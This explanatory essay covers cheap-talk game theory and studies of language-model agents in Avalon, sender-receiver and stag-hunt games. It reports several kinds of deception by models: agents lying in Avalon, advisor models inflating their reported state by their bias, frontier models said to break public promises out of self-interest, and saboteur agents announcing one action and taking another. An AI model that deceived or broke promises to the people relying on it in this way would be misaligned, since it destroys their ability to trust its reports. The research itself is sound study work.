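# Cheap talk and strategic misinformation among language-model agents, with the game of Avalon as the main example

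## Cheap talk, language-model agents and the rules of Avalon

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a board game in which a few saboteurs hide among a loyal majority. Suppose that in a five-player game, Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails because one of them secretly played a Fail card. Bob tells the others, "I played Success, so it was Alice." Alice answers, "I played Success, so it was Bob." Exactly one of them is telling the truth. If Bob is loyal, he has reasoned correctly from something he knows, but if he played the Fail card, he has good reason to say the same thing in the same tone. Nobody may turn the cards over to see who played which, so the other three players have to settle on the next team without knowing who lied.

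Game theorists call statements like Bob's *cheap talk*. The sender makes the statement, and the receiver hears it and must decide what to do. Private information is what the sender knows and the receiver does not, which here is the card Bob played. Economists developed the theory for people and firms, but it now also applies to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads a description of its situation in ordinary text and writes what it will say and do next. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) observes that when such agents compete in games with several players, their interactions commonly take the form of cheap talk.

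### What makes talk cheap

The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes.

A message is costless if it does not by itself change what anyone stands to gain or lose. Bob's accusation takes some effort, or computing time if he is a language model, but a false accusation takes no more than a true one. Talk can still have consequences, since Alice stays off the next team if the other players believe Bob. Farrell and Rabin think that people who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is cheap overlook that listeners act on what they hear, and that a speaker who shares the listener's interests loses out when the listener gets it wrong.

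A message is non-binding if the sender remains free to act differently afterwards, and unverifiable if the receiver cannot check it, at least not before having to decide. In Avalon, for example, the other players learn within a minute whether someone kept a promise to vote for a team, but by then they have all voted too.

A message that fails any one of these conditions is not cheap talk. A manufacturer that offers a ten-year warranty on its washing machines is sending a costly signal, because a maker of shoddy machines would have to pay for many repairs if it offered the same warranty. A tenant who tells a landlord what she earns and hands over payslips that the landlord can confirm with her employer is making a verifiable disclosure. A removal firm that signs a contract with a penalty clause is making a binding commitment, whereas a friend's promise to help with the move is cheap talk.

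Researchers who work with language models have largely kept the economists' definition of cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as costless, non-binding communication with no direct effect on payoffs and no way to enforce truthfulness. *Verification Required* (2026) uses a game called MixTalk, in which the receiver has tools that can check claims about part of the sender's private information but not about the rest. Some of the sender's claims are therefore checkable, and others are cheap talk, like Bob's accusation. Much ordinary business probably involves a similar mix.

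In Avalon, players may tell the others which character card they hold, or lie about it, but they may never show it. Showing it "would break the game", according to Dized's online rules guide *The Resistance*. The rule keeps claims about roles cheap talk, because a player who showed the card would prove their role.

### Facts and intentions

Farrell and Rabin treat talk about what a sender knows separately from talk about what it intends to do. A fact is settled before anyone speaks, as when Bob's card is already in the pile, but a sender can change its plans after announcing them. In one of their examples, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is driving to, hoping that they will eat together. She can still drive somewhere else, and where she wants to go depends on where she expects him to go, and so on whether she thinks he believed her.

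When a receiver hears a claim of fact, it can ask why the sender would want it to believe the claim, which is the starting point of the formal sender-receiver model. If the message is an announcement (a public, non-binding statement of what an agent is going to do), the receiver should also ask whether the sender would still want to follow through once believed.

A short message can contain both a claim of fact and an announcement of what the player will do. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested how well software can spot deceptive messages in Avalon games between humans. For one of their prompts, they had a Gemini model write a new example based on all the deceptive messages in their data. It wrote "i'm good, so i'll vote yes on this party", which an honest player could also write word for word. Nobody can check during the game whether the player is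 good, but everybody can check the promised vote as soon as the votes are revealed.

Agents also make claims about both facts and intentions when they negotiate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies two agents that share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that need particular combinations of these resources. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything that round. An agent can tell its partner which projects it has (a fact) and what it means to buy (an intention), but the partner can't confirm either before spending its own budget.

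### How language models pass messages

A language model produces text in response to other text, its prompt. For two models to talk, a program copies what one has written into the other's prompt. In Yao and colleagues' game, the receiving agent reads "The other party said:" followed by the message. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier attempts to have language models play Avalon, joined the players' statements into a running transcript. Each model read the transcript so far, along with the rules, its role and a summary of the earlier rounds, and then added a few sentences. Usually no step in this process checks whether a statement is true.

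Actions are handled separately from discussion. When a model in AvalonBench answered "I would like to choose players 1, 3, and 4 for the team", a second model converted the sentence into a set of numbers, and the game program carried out the choice. The players then receive a record of what happened. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played Avalon repeatedly, and each received its secret role, the history of missions and votes, and the transcript of the discussion. The game program ensures that the history is accurate, but nothing checks the claims players make in the transcript. Both appear as plain text in the same prompt, so the model itself has to distinguish the reliable record from the unverified claims.

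Yao and colleagues gave each agent a private scratchpad for its reasoning, which its partner never saw. The experimenters could read the scratchpad and compare what the agent planned with what it told its partner, which is harder to do with human subjects.

### The rules with five players

Don Eskridge designed Avalon as a successor to his earlier game *The Resistance*, and Indie Boards and Cards published it in 2012. Five to ten people can play. In a five-player game, the three Good players are Merlin and two Loyal Servants, and the two Evil players are the Assassin and one Minion. At the start, the Evil players learn who their partner is, and Merlin learns who both Evil players are. The Servants learn only their own role, so to a Servant any two of the other four players could be Evil, which makes six possible pairs.

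The game runs for at most five quests (many papers call them missions), with teams of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players. In Ellawela's version each quest goes like this:

1. The current leader proposes a team of the required size and explains the choice.
2. Everyone discusses the proposal. Each agent speaks once, in a fixed order beginning with the leader, in about two sentences.
3. All five players vote at the same time, and everyone sees who voted how. If a majority approves, the team goes. If not, the next player becomes leader and proposes again.
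4. Each member of the team hands in a card without showing it. A Good player has to play Success; an Evil player is free to play Success or Fail. A single Fail sinks the quest, and the table learns how many Fails there were but not who played them.

Other versions place the discussion elsewhere; Light and colleagues put it between one quest and the next proposal. Versions also differ on what happens when players keep rejecting teams. In both of these studies, the fifth proposal in a row passes automatically, whereas under the rules that Dized gives, Evil wins after a fifth rejection. Under either rule, the Good players cannot keep rejecting teams until they feel sure.

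Evil wins the game if three quests fail. If three quests succeed, the Assassin names one player. Evil still wins if that player is Merlin, and otherwise Good wins.

The team sizes make talk more important than it first appears. Only two of the five quests take a team of two, so Good needs at least one success with a team of three, and the only team of three without an Evil player is the three Good players. Any other team of three succeeds only if the Evil players on it choose not to sabotage the quest. A Servant who proposes herself and two others at random has a one-in-six chance of picking the all-Good team.

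Merlin could simply name the Evil players, but any player can make the same accusation about anyone, and the Assassin is listening for clues to Merlin's identity. Light and colleagues describe a game in which a player analyzes the votes on a failed quest, accuses two others of being Evil and proposes a team without them. One of the accused then reveals himself as the Assassin and correctly names the accuser as Merlin, because the analysis was too good for a Servant. For this reason, Servants sometimes pretend to know more than they do so that the Assassin will guess them instead. Merlin's accusation is still cheap talk in the strict sense, because all the harm comes from what the Assassin concludes on hearing it.

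Some studies change these rules. In *AVCORP*, a collection of 250 games with dialogue written by language models, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the five players but removed Merlin and the Assassin, and arranged for every proposed team to win its vote. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) used six players, four Good and two Evil, with teams of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4. It also dropped the special roles, to focus on detecting deception rather than producing it. For testing, both Clay and colleagues and Saad and colleagues used human games with six players and two further roles: Percival, a Good player who sees Merlin and one impostor without knowing which is which, and Morgana, the Evil impostor. These choices affect the results, because a Good player with no Merlin to protect has much less reason to mislead anyone. A method that catches liars well in that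 version may do worse where both sides lie.

### Talk and action at the table

Everything a player does in Avalon is either talk or a move that changes the state of the game.

| What the player does | What the others see | What it changes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses, claims a role, makes an excuse, announces a vote | The words | Nothing |
| Proposes a team, as leader | The team | Puts that team to the vote |
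| Votes | Every player's vote | Sends the team or blocks it |
| Plays a quest card | The number of Fails only | A single Fail sinks the quest |
| Names Merlin, as Assassin | The guess | Decides the game |

A sample round from Saad and colleagues shows how much talk can surround a single action. After a two-member quest fails, a Good player accuses one of the saboteurs, who deflects. Another Good player expresses uncertainty, and the second saboteur claims to be well suited to lead the next team. These four statements leave the score unchanged and can affect only whom the players trust.

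Actions can mislead as well. An Evil player may play Success on an early quest to look loyal, a strategy that Ellawela's agents used and that human players call the "sleeper agent". This is closer to the washing-machine warranty than to cheap talk, because it sets Evil back by giving Good one of the three successes it needs.

### Why it helps to know the roles

Saad and colleagues say that an agent deceives a target when it intentionally leads the target to form or keep a belief that the agent itself thinks is false, in order to advance its own goal. In most real settings, an outsider would struggle to show any of this because it depends on what the speaker believed and wanted. In Avalon, the experimenter deals the roles and therefore knows which accusations are correct and much of what each player knew. A Servant who accuses an innocent player may be making an honest error, but the Minion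 cannot be, because the Minion knows who the two Evil players are. The Minion's accusation is strategic misinformation, which is false or misleading content that the sender puts out because it serves the sender's goal.

Known roles also let researchers score actions without interpreting dialogue. *SocialGym* (2026), which includes *The Resistance*, covers 1,265 proposed teams and measures how often a loyal leader picked a team with no saboteur, compared with a random team of the same size. A random team would have contained a saboteur 79% of the time. The same data show how often loyal voters approved teams with and without a saboteur.

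However, no one can tell from a player's role alone which of that player's sentences are deceptive. Saboteurs say many true things, and Good players may deceive others to hide Merlin. Clay and colleagues used 2,384 messages from 20 human games, of which 82% were labelled true and 18% deceptive, but they admit that they struggled to label the messages accurately. To train their older, non-conversational models, they used data from Mafia, a similar game, where no one had labelled individual messages. They marked every line spoken by a mafioso as deceptive, which must have mislabelled many true remarks.

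## Reporting a fact: how much a costless message can reveal

When Bob says that he played Success, his listeners do not know whether he wants them to win or lose. Economists started with an easier case, in which the receiver knows exactly how far the sender's interests differ from her own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can convey by cheap talk in that case. Theorists still use its model, known as the Crawford-Sobel model, as the benchmark for reports of fact.

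Suppose Nadia runs a department and knows how much extra money it needs next year. Tom, the finance director, has a reserve of £1 million and decides how much of it she gets. The need, *s*, can be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions), and Tom considers every value equally likely. He wants his grant, *a*, to match the need, so his loss is the squared error, (*a* − *s*)². Nadia wants a bit more than the department needs, so her loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is her bias, which Tom knows. If *b* is 0.12 and the department needs 0.50, Nadia would most like a grant of 0.62.

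Nadia sends Tom one message, which he can't check, and then he picks the grant. With squared losses, his best choice after any message is the average of the needs for which Nadia would send it.

### Honesty and babbling

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Nadia always reports the true need and Tom always grants what she reports. Tom has no reason to change, but Nadia can gain by exaggerating. When the department needs 0.50, she can report 0.62, and Tom will grant the 0.62 she wants. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium for any *b* above zero.

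Tom might respond by subtracting 0.12 from every report, but then Nadia would do best to report 0.74. A more complex code would not help either, because if Tom could work out the exact need from Nadia's message, she could send the message for 0.62 when the need is 0.50.

At the other extreme, Nadia might write the same sentence every year, or pick her message at random. Tom learns nothing from it, so he ignores it and grants 0.50, the average need. Since Tom ignores every message, Nadia gains nothing by changing hers. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and receivers rightly ignore them. It exists whatever the value of *b*, even if Nadia and Tom want exactly the same grant. Tom's average loss under babbling is 1/12, or about 0.083.

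### Why the messages become intervals

Nadia can also be truthful but vague, which falls between full honesty and babbling. Suppose she has two messages, "a modest amount" and "a large amount", and Tom gives a bigger grant in response to the second. Nadia will send whichever message gets her the grant closer to what she wants. At one level of need, the two grants are equally close. She says "modest" below that level and "large" above it, so Tom learns only which interval the need lies in. With more messages, the same reasoning applies to each pair of neighbouring grants.

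There can't be very many intervals, though. When the need falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, Nadia is indifferent between the lower and higher grants, so both must be equally far from the amount she wants, which is the boundary plus *b*. The lower grant is an average of needs below the boundary, so it falls short of that amount by at least *b*, and the higher grant exceeds it by just as much. Neighbouring grants are therefore at least 2*b* apart, and only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

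The lengths of the intervals follow from the same condition. Call the boundary *t*, the length of the interval below it *L* and the length of the interval above it *U*. Every need is equally likely, so Tom grants the midpoint of whichever interval Nadia indicates:

- The lower grant is *t* − *L*/2, which is *b* + *L*/2 less than Nadia wants.
- The higher grant is *t* + *U*/2, which is *U*/2 − *b* more than she wants.

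Setting the two distances equal gives *U* = *L* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because Nadia is tempted to exaggerate. If "large" led to a grant only slightly bigger than "modest" did, she would also say "large" when the need was modest.

### A worked example

With *b* = 0.12, the second interval has to be 0.48 longer than the first. The two lengths add up to 1, so they are 0.26 and 0.74. If the need is below 0.26, Nadia says "modest" and Tom grants 0.13. Otherwise, she says "large" and he grants 0.63. If the department needs exactly 0.26, the boundary value, Nadia wants 0.38, and both grants are 0.25 away from that.

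Three intervals would have to be *L*, *L* + 0.48 and *L* + 0.96 long. Their lengths add up to more than 1 even if *L* is zero, so this bias allows at most two intervals.

Tom's average loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or about 0.035, which is less than half of his loss under babbling. Nadia's average loss is larger by *b*², at about 0.050. If she could commit to full honesty before learning the need, Tom would lose nothing and she would lose only *b*², or 0.014. Both would be better off, but cheap talk doesn't bind the sender.

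In general, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Even a small bias makes the message much less precise. If Nadia wants £10,000 more than the department needs (*b* = 0.01), the most she can convey is which of seven intervals the need falls in, and the top interval runs from about £737,000 to £1 million.

Once *b* reaches 0.25, Nadia can convey nothing. Two intervals would have lengths 0.5 − 2*b* and 0.5 + 2*b*, and at *b* = 0.25 the first shrinks to zero. At that bias, she wants 0.25 even if the department needs nothing. An honest "nothing" would get her 0 and an uninformative message would get her 0.50, both 0.25 away from what she wants. With any larger bias, she strictly prefers the uninformative message. She can only babble, even though she and Tom would still agree that a department with a large need should get more than a department with none.

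The model also leaves open which equilibrium the players end up in. At *b* = 0.12 they might use the two intervals, or they might babble. Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is better for both sides if they judge it before the sender learns the facts. Afterwards the sender may disagree. At a need of 0.25, for example, Nadia wants 0.37, and the 0.50 that she would get under babbling is closer to this than the 0.13 she gets for saying "modest". (Nearly forty years later, Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect steps in the original proof that interval equilibria exist. They supplied a correct one, and the theorem stands.)

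### People say more than they should

Cai and Wang tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006). In each round a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed the number to the sender. The sender's message took the form "The number I received is 9". The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9, and earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action was higher than the number by *d*, an amount both players knew. No two students played together more than once, so a sender had no reputation to protect.

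As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when their interests were further from the receivers'. The correlation between the number and the message fell from 0.92 at *d* = 0.5 to 0.39 at *d* = 4. But the only equilibrium at *d* = 4 is babbling, where the correlation is zero. Receivers also paid more attention to the messages than the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.54 between messages and actions rather than zero. Economists call this pattern overcommunication.

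Many of the messages were false. At *d* = 4, senders claimed to have seen a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, though the computer had picked 9 in only 112 of them. In 44% of the rounds where they claimed a 5, the true number was 1. A sender who sees a 1 wants the receiver to choose 5, so claiming a 5 is the best move if the receiver will believe it. Cai and Wang call senders who do this "liars", and receivers who see through them and subtract *d* "inverters". Other senders told the truth, and other receivers believed what they read. About three-quarters of the students fitted one of the types in this scheme, in which each type reasons one step further than the last.

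Because senders and receivers were of mixed types, informative messages did not always lead to good decisions. At *d* = 2, messages tracked the numbers more closely than in the most informative equilibrium (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.50), and receivers also followed the messages more closely. Yet the correlation between numbers and actions was 0.62, below the 0.71 that the theory predicts. An inverter errs by correcting an honest sender's message for exaggeration, and a believer errs by taking a liar's message at face value. At *d* = 4, receivers earned an average of 66 points a round, compared with the roughly 72 they would have earned in the babbling equilibrium, where they ignore the messages. Neither side moved closer to the theory over 31 rounds of practice.

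*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found that Taiwanese students also overcommunicated, but they played closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible numbers instead of five.

*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested whether overcommunication depends on the format of the messages, using 74 people in Pittsburgh. Some senders reported a hidden number between −100 and 100 by choosing a number on a slider, and others typed free text. The sender wanted the receiver to choose an action 40 or 80 higher than the hidden number. Receivers' actions tracked the hidden number more closely with free text (a correlation of 0.64) than with the slider (0.47). It is easier to be vague in words than with a number, and Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to reduce overcommunication. Free text also raised earnings, and most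 of the gain went to the senders, in the rounds where the conflict was so large that only babbling is an equilibrium.

The reason people behave like this is less settled. They may dislike lying, or they may think only one or two steps ahead, as Cai and Wang's types do. A simple aversion to lying fits poorly with the experiments in *Strategic Information Transmission and Social Preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025), where some senders deceived receivers even when the two had no conflict of interest.

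### Language models in the sender's seat

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in Nadia's position. Each prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias and what each side wanted, and told it to send one short message without explanation. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers tested five levels of bias, from 0 to 0.12, using the same 200 states in every condition.

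They registered their plan in advance and carried it out with 12,000 calls across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Later they added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. These and some further tests brought the total to 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the combined results because about 16% of its replies broke the required format.

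A statistical procedure, rather than a person or language model, played Tom's part as the receiver. The researchers gave it most of a model's messages along with the true states, so that it could learn how the two were related, and it then estimated the states behind the remaining messages. They fitted it separately for each model, bias and version of the prompt, so it resembles a finance director who has read well over a hundred of Nadia's old requests and later found out what her department really needed each time.

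To measure how much the messages revealed, they divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and calculated the *normalized mutual information* between the true bin and the bin the receiver estimated. This measure is 1 if the messages reveal the bin perfectly and 0 if the sender babbles. The table compares the models (excluding Llama) with the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
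|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, but always far more than the theory allows. At the largest bias, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as they would in equilibrium. The models revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty.

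The models mostly wrote a bare number, typically the true state plus the bias, although they were free to write something vague, such as "somewhere in the upper part of the range". At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the state itself. The experimental receiver could easily learn to undo a constant addition, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. At *b* = 0.12, their median loss was 0.016, slightly more than the 0.014 they would have lost by being perfectly honest.

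### Are the models honest by default?

The messages don't support the conclusion that language models are honest unless something pushes them to lie. If the true state is 0.50 and a model reports 0.62, its report is false, even if a well-informed receiver can recover the truth from it. The 99.5% figure combines all three versions of the prompt, so the reminder to be accurate and honest can't have stopped much of the inflation at that level of bias.

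Like Cai and Wang's liars, the models added exactly *b*, which is the best strategy against a receiver who takes the number literally because it produces the action the sender wants most. The prompt didn't specify whether the receiver would be trusting or suspicious. The models' behaviour is therefore consistent both with a first step of strategic reasoning, in which the sender expects to be believed and so asks for what it wants, and with some leaning towards openness.

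The models may not have been lying. The prompt stated that the receiver would choose an action after reading the message, so a bare "0.62" could be a recommended action instead of a claim about the state. A recommendation can be self-serving without being false. In Cai and Wang's experiment, the senders' messages could not be read as recommendations because they always began with "The number I received is". Requiring the models to begin with "The true state is" would have shown more clearly whether they were lying.

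A receiver who knows about the inflation subtracts 0.12 and recovers the truth. One who takes every number at face value ends up 0.12 too high and loses 0.014 on average, less than half of the 0.035 he would lose in the best equilibrium. At these biases, a gullible receiver therefore does better with an exaggerating language model than a sophisticated one does with Nadia.

Another receiver might get almost nothing out of the same messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tried a procedure that compared the messages' general meaning, as represented by a standard language-processing tool. It could not recover the value of a number such as 0.0592, so the models appeared to be close to babbling. Their main procedure was flawed too, because it took the first number in each message, reading "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. In one of the later tests, this error made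 a set of precise messages from GPT-5.5 at the smallest bias look almost uninformative (0.17, against 0.54 after the correction). The error was not detectable from within the procedure. The researchers found it when they read the messages, and they now recommend this check for all such studies.

That later test checked whether the models could be strategically vague at all. The researchers told each model how many intervals the equilibrium had and counted how often its message named a correct one. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four older models almost never did. Without the hint, no model used the equilibrium. The reasoning models correctly stated what each side wanted in 41 of 45 checks, so misunderstanding the game is unlikely to be why they didn't use it.

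Still, a model can name the right interval after a hint without having worked out the strategy. The formula for the intervals is standard, and the models have very likely seen it in their training data. As a control, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium to exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named one of the true intervals in 9 to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, and usually followed the false number with messages like "Interval 9". GPT-5.5's earlier success may only show that it can split a range into a given number of pieces.

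I think the most serious problem for the honest-by-default reading is that the models had no reason to be vague.

The receiver in this experiment had already learned how each model wrote, so a fully revealing sender loses only *b*². At the largest bias, that loss is 0.014, compared with 0.050 for a sender who uses the two equilibrium intervals. When the hint led models to report intervals, their own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what the models would do when being vague benefits the sender.

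The comparison with people gives little reason to think that the models were much more forthcoming. The largest bias the models faced was 0.12 on a scale of length 1, about half the bias that rules out communication altogether. The closest match in Cai and Wang's game is *d* = 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 9, where the most informative equilibrium also has two intervals. The students' messages also tracked the truth closely there, with a correlation of 0.90, although correlation and mutual information are different measures. No model faced a conflict like the one at *d* = 4, where the students' messages became much less reliable.

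The results may also not carry over to other models. Some of the developers have since released newer ones, and none of the eight tested had any training in this game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which simple programs that learned the game by trial and error also tended to reveal less as the bias grew. A language model rewarded over thousands of rounds against a receiver who adapts might learn to be vague, or to exaggerate less predictably. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested only reports of fact, and the evidence on promises is less encouraging. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

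In all of these experiments, the receiver is also told, or can learn, the direction and size of the sender's bias. If Tom thought Nadia was equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.12, a report of 0.62 could mean that she needed 0.62 or 0.50. He could grant 0.56 and be wrong by only 0.06, because even a biased Nadia wants roughly what he wants. A Servant in Avalon can't compromise this way, because the same accusation may come from Merlin or from a Minion, who want opposite outcomes.

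## Announcing an intention: when talk helps agents coordinate

Nadia's messages report a fact, but a message can also announce a plan. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such announcements, using the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together.

The town has three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. Susan and Roberto get 3 points each if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 each if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, neither gains anything, and anyone who went to the station loses 2 points. As they walk to their separate cars, Susan says that she is going to Eatery 2.

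Her announcement is *self-committing*, which means that if she thinks Roberto believes it, she wants to carry it out, because she expects to find him at Eatery 2. It is also *self-signalling*, which means that she wants him to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to Eatery 3, she would gain nothing by sending him to Eatery 2. Farrell and Rabin consider a message that passes both tests highly credible. They expect the pair to do better by talking than by following convention, which might send both to the station because it is the obvious place to meet.

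Now suppose that Susan and Roberto share a project. Each gets 7 points if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Roberto does, Susan gains a point by slacking. If she promises to work hard, the promise fails both tests. She has no reason to keep it, and she wants Roberto to believe it whatever she plans, because his hard work gains her 2 points either way.

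Saying "I'll play Success" fails in Avalon for much the same reason. The promise is true when a Loyal Servant makes it, because the rules require Loyal Servants to play Success. But a Minion who plans to sabotage the quest wants a place on the team just as much, so it will make the same promise and has a reason to break it once chosen.

### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between a stag and rabbits. If both hunt the stag, they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits, they get 7 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8 because she has the rabbits to herself.

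Artemis announces that she will hunt the stag. Her announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and joins in, Artemis gets 9 from the stag and only 8 from rabbits. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that it is not self-signalling. If Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still prefers Calliope to chase the stag, since that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. She would say "stag" whatever she intended, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the announcement. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously, but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag.

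If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt the stag with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 9*p* from hunting the stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits. The stag is the better choice only if she is more than 7/8, or 87.5%, sure that Artemis will hunt it too.

Aumann's objection depends on the extra point a rabbit hunter gets by misleading the other hunter. If hunting rabbits always earned 7 points, Artemis would have no reason to lie about her plans. The best-known experiments with language models use this easier kind of stag hunt.

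### One word among four players

In these experiments, four players choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, they get 10 points each. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the others do, and anyone who hunts stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hare.

Suppose a player thinks that each of the other three will independently hunt the stag with probability *p*. All three join with probability *p*³, so hunting the stag is worth 10*p*³ points on average. That exceeds the 3 points from hare only if *p*³ is above 0.3, so *p* must be above about 67%. If each of the others is 60% likely to join, all three do so only about 22% of the time, and hunting the stag is worth about 2.2 points on average.

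Language models may not choose independently, because similar models may well make similar choices. If the other three always chose alike, an agent would do better to choose the stag as soon as the others were 30% likely to choose it.

All-stag and all-hare are both equilibria, so the players need some way to settle on the better one. Announcing "stag" is self-committing, because if the others believe it and join in, the speaker gets 10 by hunting stag and only 3 by hunting hare. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whether or not anyone believes the announcement, so they neither gain nor lose by lying.

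In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played this game for three rounds. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". Some agents first tried words such as "together" and "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

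Groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. The 52.2% rate is consistent with the point about similar models, although each pair still has to guess what the other will do.

The prompt for agents with a channel also told them to send a message that "will help you coordinate with others", a hint that the silent groups did not get. Some of the improvement may come from this hint rather than from the messages themselves.

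Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they tested those models in a different game. In this *public goods game*, each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and the agents may then pay to punish one another. The test of GPT-4o and o1-preview used a multiplier of 4, so an agent got back one token for every token it contributed and lost nothing by keeping a promise to contribute, apart from any punishment. In that test, talk raised cooperation from 0% to 100%.

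With a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so it gains by breaking its promise. Talk raised the original four models' contributions from 48% to 71%, but their average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Another possible explanation is that the games with talk ended after six rounds instead of the stated ten. With a multiplier of 4, full cooperation should earn each agent 80 tokens a round, or 800 over ten rounds, but the paper reports an average of 480, which is exactly six rounds' worth. If the games with talk did end after six rounds, the agents at the lower multiplier earned about 21 tokens a round with talk and 18 without it, so talk did not reduce their earnings.

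### Adding a saboteur

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same one-word Stag Hunt to test what happens when an announcement is false. They ran 720 trials of five rounds each, split equally among three groups of four models. The first group was the four models from the earlier experiment, and the other two groups replaced one or two of them with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

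Even with no saboteur, all four agents in the first group hunted the stag in only 77% of rounds, well below the earlier 96.7%. This test had more rounds and less randomness in the models' output, but the benefit of a one-word message still appears less dependable than the first result suggested.

The researchers then replaced one agent, chosen at random in each trial, with a Byzantine agent, which was programmed to announce one action and take another. The name comes from a classic computer science problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The Byzantine agent was a fixed program rather than a language model, and it broadcast "stag" and chose hare every time. In a milder version, it chose hare only half the time on average.

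The rules require all four players to hunt the stag, so one agent that always hunts hare necessarily reduces group success to zero. The experiment is more informative about how the other agents react. The table shows the percentage of these other agents in the first group that hunted the stag in each round.

| Byzantine agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
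| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, hunting hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One, always hunting hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunting hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

Almost every agent believed the announcements at first, and more than half stopped hunting the stag after a single betrayal. Giving up is the right response to a player that always hunts hare, because each further attempt at the stag earns 0 instead of 3.

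Averaging across models obscures a sharp difference in how they responded to betrayal. El Mir and colleagues found that, after the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the trial in all 32 of their trials, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. The models that gave up on the stag earned 2.42 points a round, and the ones that kept hunting it earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one trial, Qwen noted that the same player had hunted hare every time, but took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and chose the stag again.

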